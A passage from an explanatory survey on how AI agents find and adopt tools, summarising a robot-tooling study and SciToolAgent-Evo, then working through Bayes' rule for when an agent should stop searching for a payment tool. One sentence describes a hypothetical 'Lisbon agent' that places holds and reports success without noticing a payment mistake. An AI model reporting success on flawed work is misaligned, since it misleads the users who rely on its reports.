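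With a real robot in an office building, successes rose from 12 out of 30 runs to all 30. Half of those runs used tasks the coding agent had already worked on. On the three new tasks, successes rose from nine out of 15 to all 15, and five of the six extra successes came from one task, measuring the length of a patrol. On another test, the tools reduced the average error in locating objects from 33 metres to 25, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team (2026), in *Learning to Live*, has since included the method in a system for robots that operate continuously.

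The Lisbon agent would show few signs of trouble, because it places two holds easily and reports success. Only a comparison with a second agent might catch the mistake, and only if the second agent considers payment.

In *SciToolAgent-Evo*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that acquires unfamiliar scientific tools instead of building new ones. It starts with full descriptions of half the tools in a collection and only sparse information about the rest. For each step of a task, it writes a request and looks for a match among the tools it knows. It then uses a decision rule to choose between the best match and an unfamiliar tool, based on how well the best match fits, how much better it fits than the second best, and how often exploring has helped before. The rule also gives a bonus to an option the agent has little experience with.

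When an unfamiliar tool works, the agent completes the tool's description and adds it to the tools it knows. On 900 tasks in biology, chemistry and materials science, the agent answered 64.3% correctly with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 52.2% for the best alternative. Without the step that adds new tools, its accuracy in choosing tools fell from 67.2% to 51.5%. On the hardest tasks, which needed five to ten tools, it answered only 33% correctly.

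Tang and colleagues show that an agent can learn when its known tools are a poor fit. But the agent knows from the start that other tools exist, and the decision rule applies only to needs it has written down. It also seems to count a tool as successful if the run succeeds, so it could accept a tool that returns incomplete data without an error.

### When to stop searching

A failed search is evidence that the tool doesn't exist, but the agent may just have searched badly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the catalogue contains a payment tool and that, if it does, each independent search has a 50% chance of finding it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the tool exists after *n* failed searches is:

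P(exists after *n* failures) = 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.4)

After three failures, this is 0.075 / 0.475, or about 16%. The chance that the next search succeeds is half of that.

| Failed searches | Chance that the tool exists | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

An agent should search again if the chance of success times the value of finding the tool exceeds the effort of searching. If the tool is worth ten times the effort of a search, the agent should continue while the chance is above 10%, so it should stop after three failures. If the tool is worth a hundred times the effort, the agent should stop after seven. It only needs to consider the next search, because each failure lowers the chance of success.

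The result depends heavily on the assumption that each search has a 50% chance of finding the payment tool if it exists. On MCP-Atlas, SING's top five results included only about 32% of the needed servers. If each search had a 32% chance of finding the tool, there would still be a 32% chance that it exists after three failed searches.

The searches must also be independent, but repeating the same words will usually return the same results. Suppose half of all tools are described clearly enough for any search to find them, and the rest so poorly that no search will. The first search still has a 50% chance of finding an existing tool, but if it fails, the chance that the tool exists stays at 43% however often the agent tries again. The agent should therefore change its approach each time, for example by naming the operation differently, browsing the servers that deal with hotels, or asking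 the user where the company keeps its payment tools.

A developer can estimate both numbers from past searches if someone has checked whether the tool existed each time a search failed. When the agent stops after three failures, it should tell the user that it found no payment tool, not that none exists, because there is still a 16% chance that one does.
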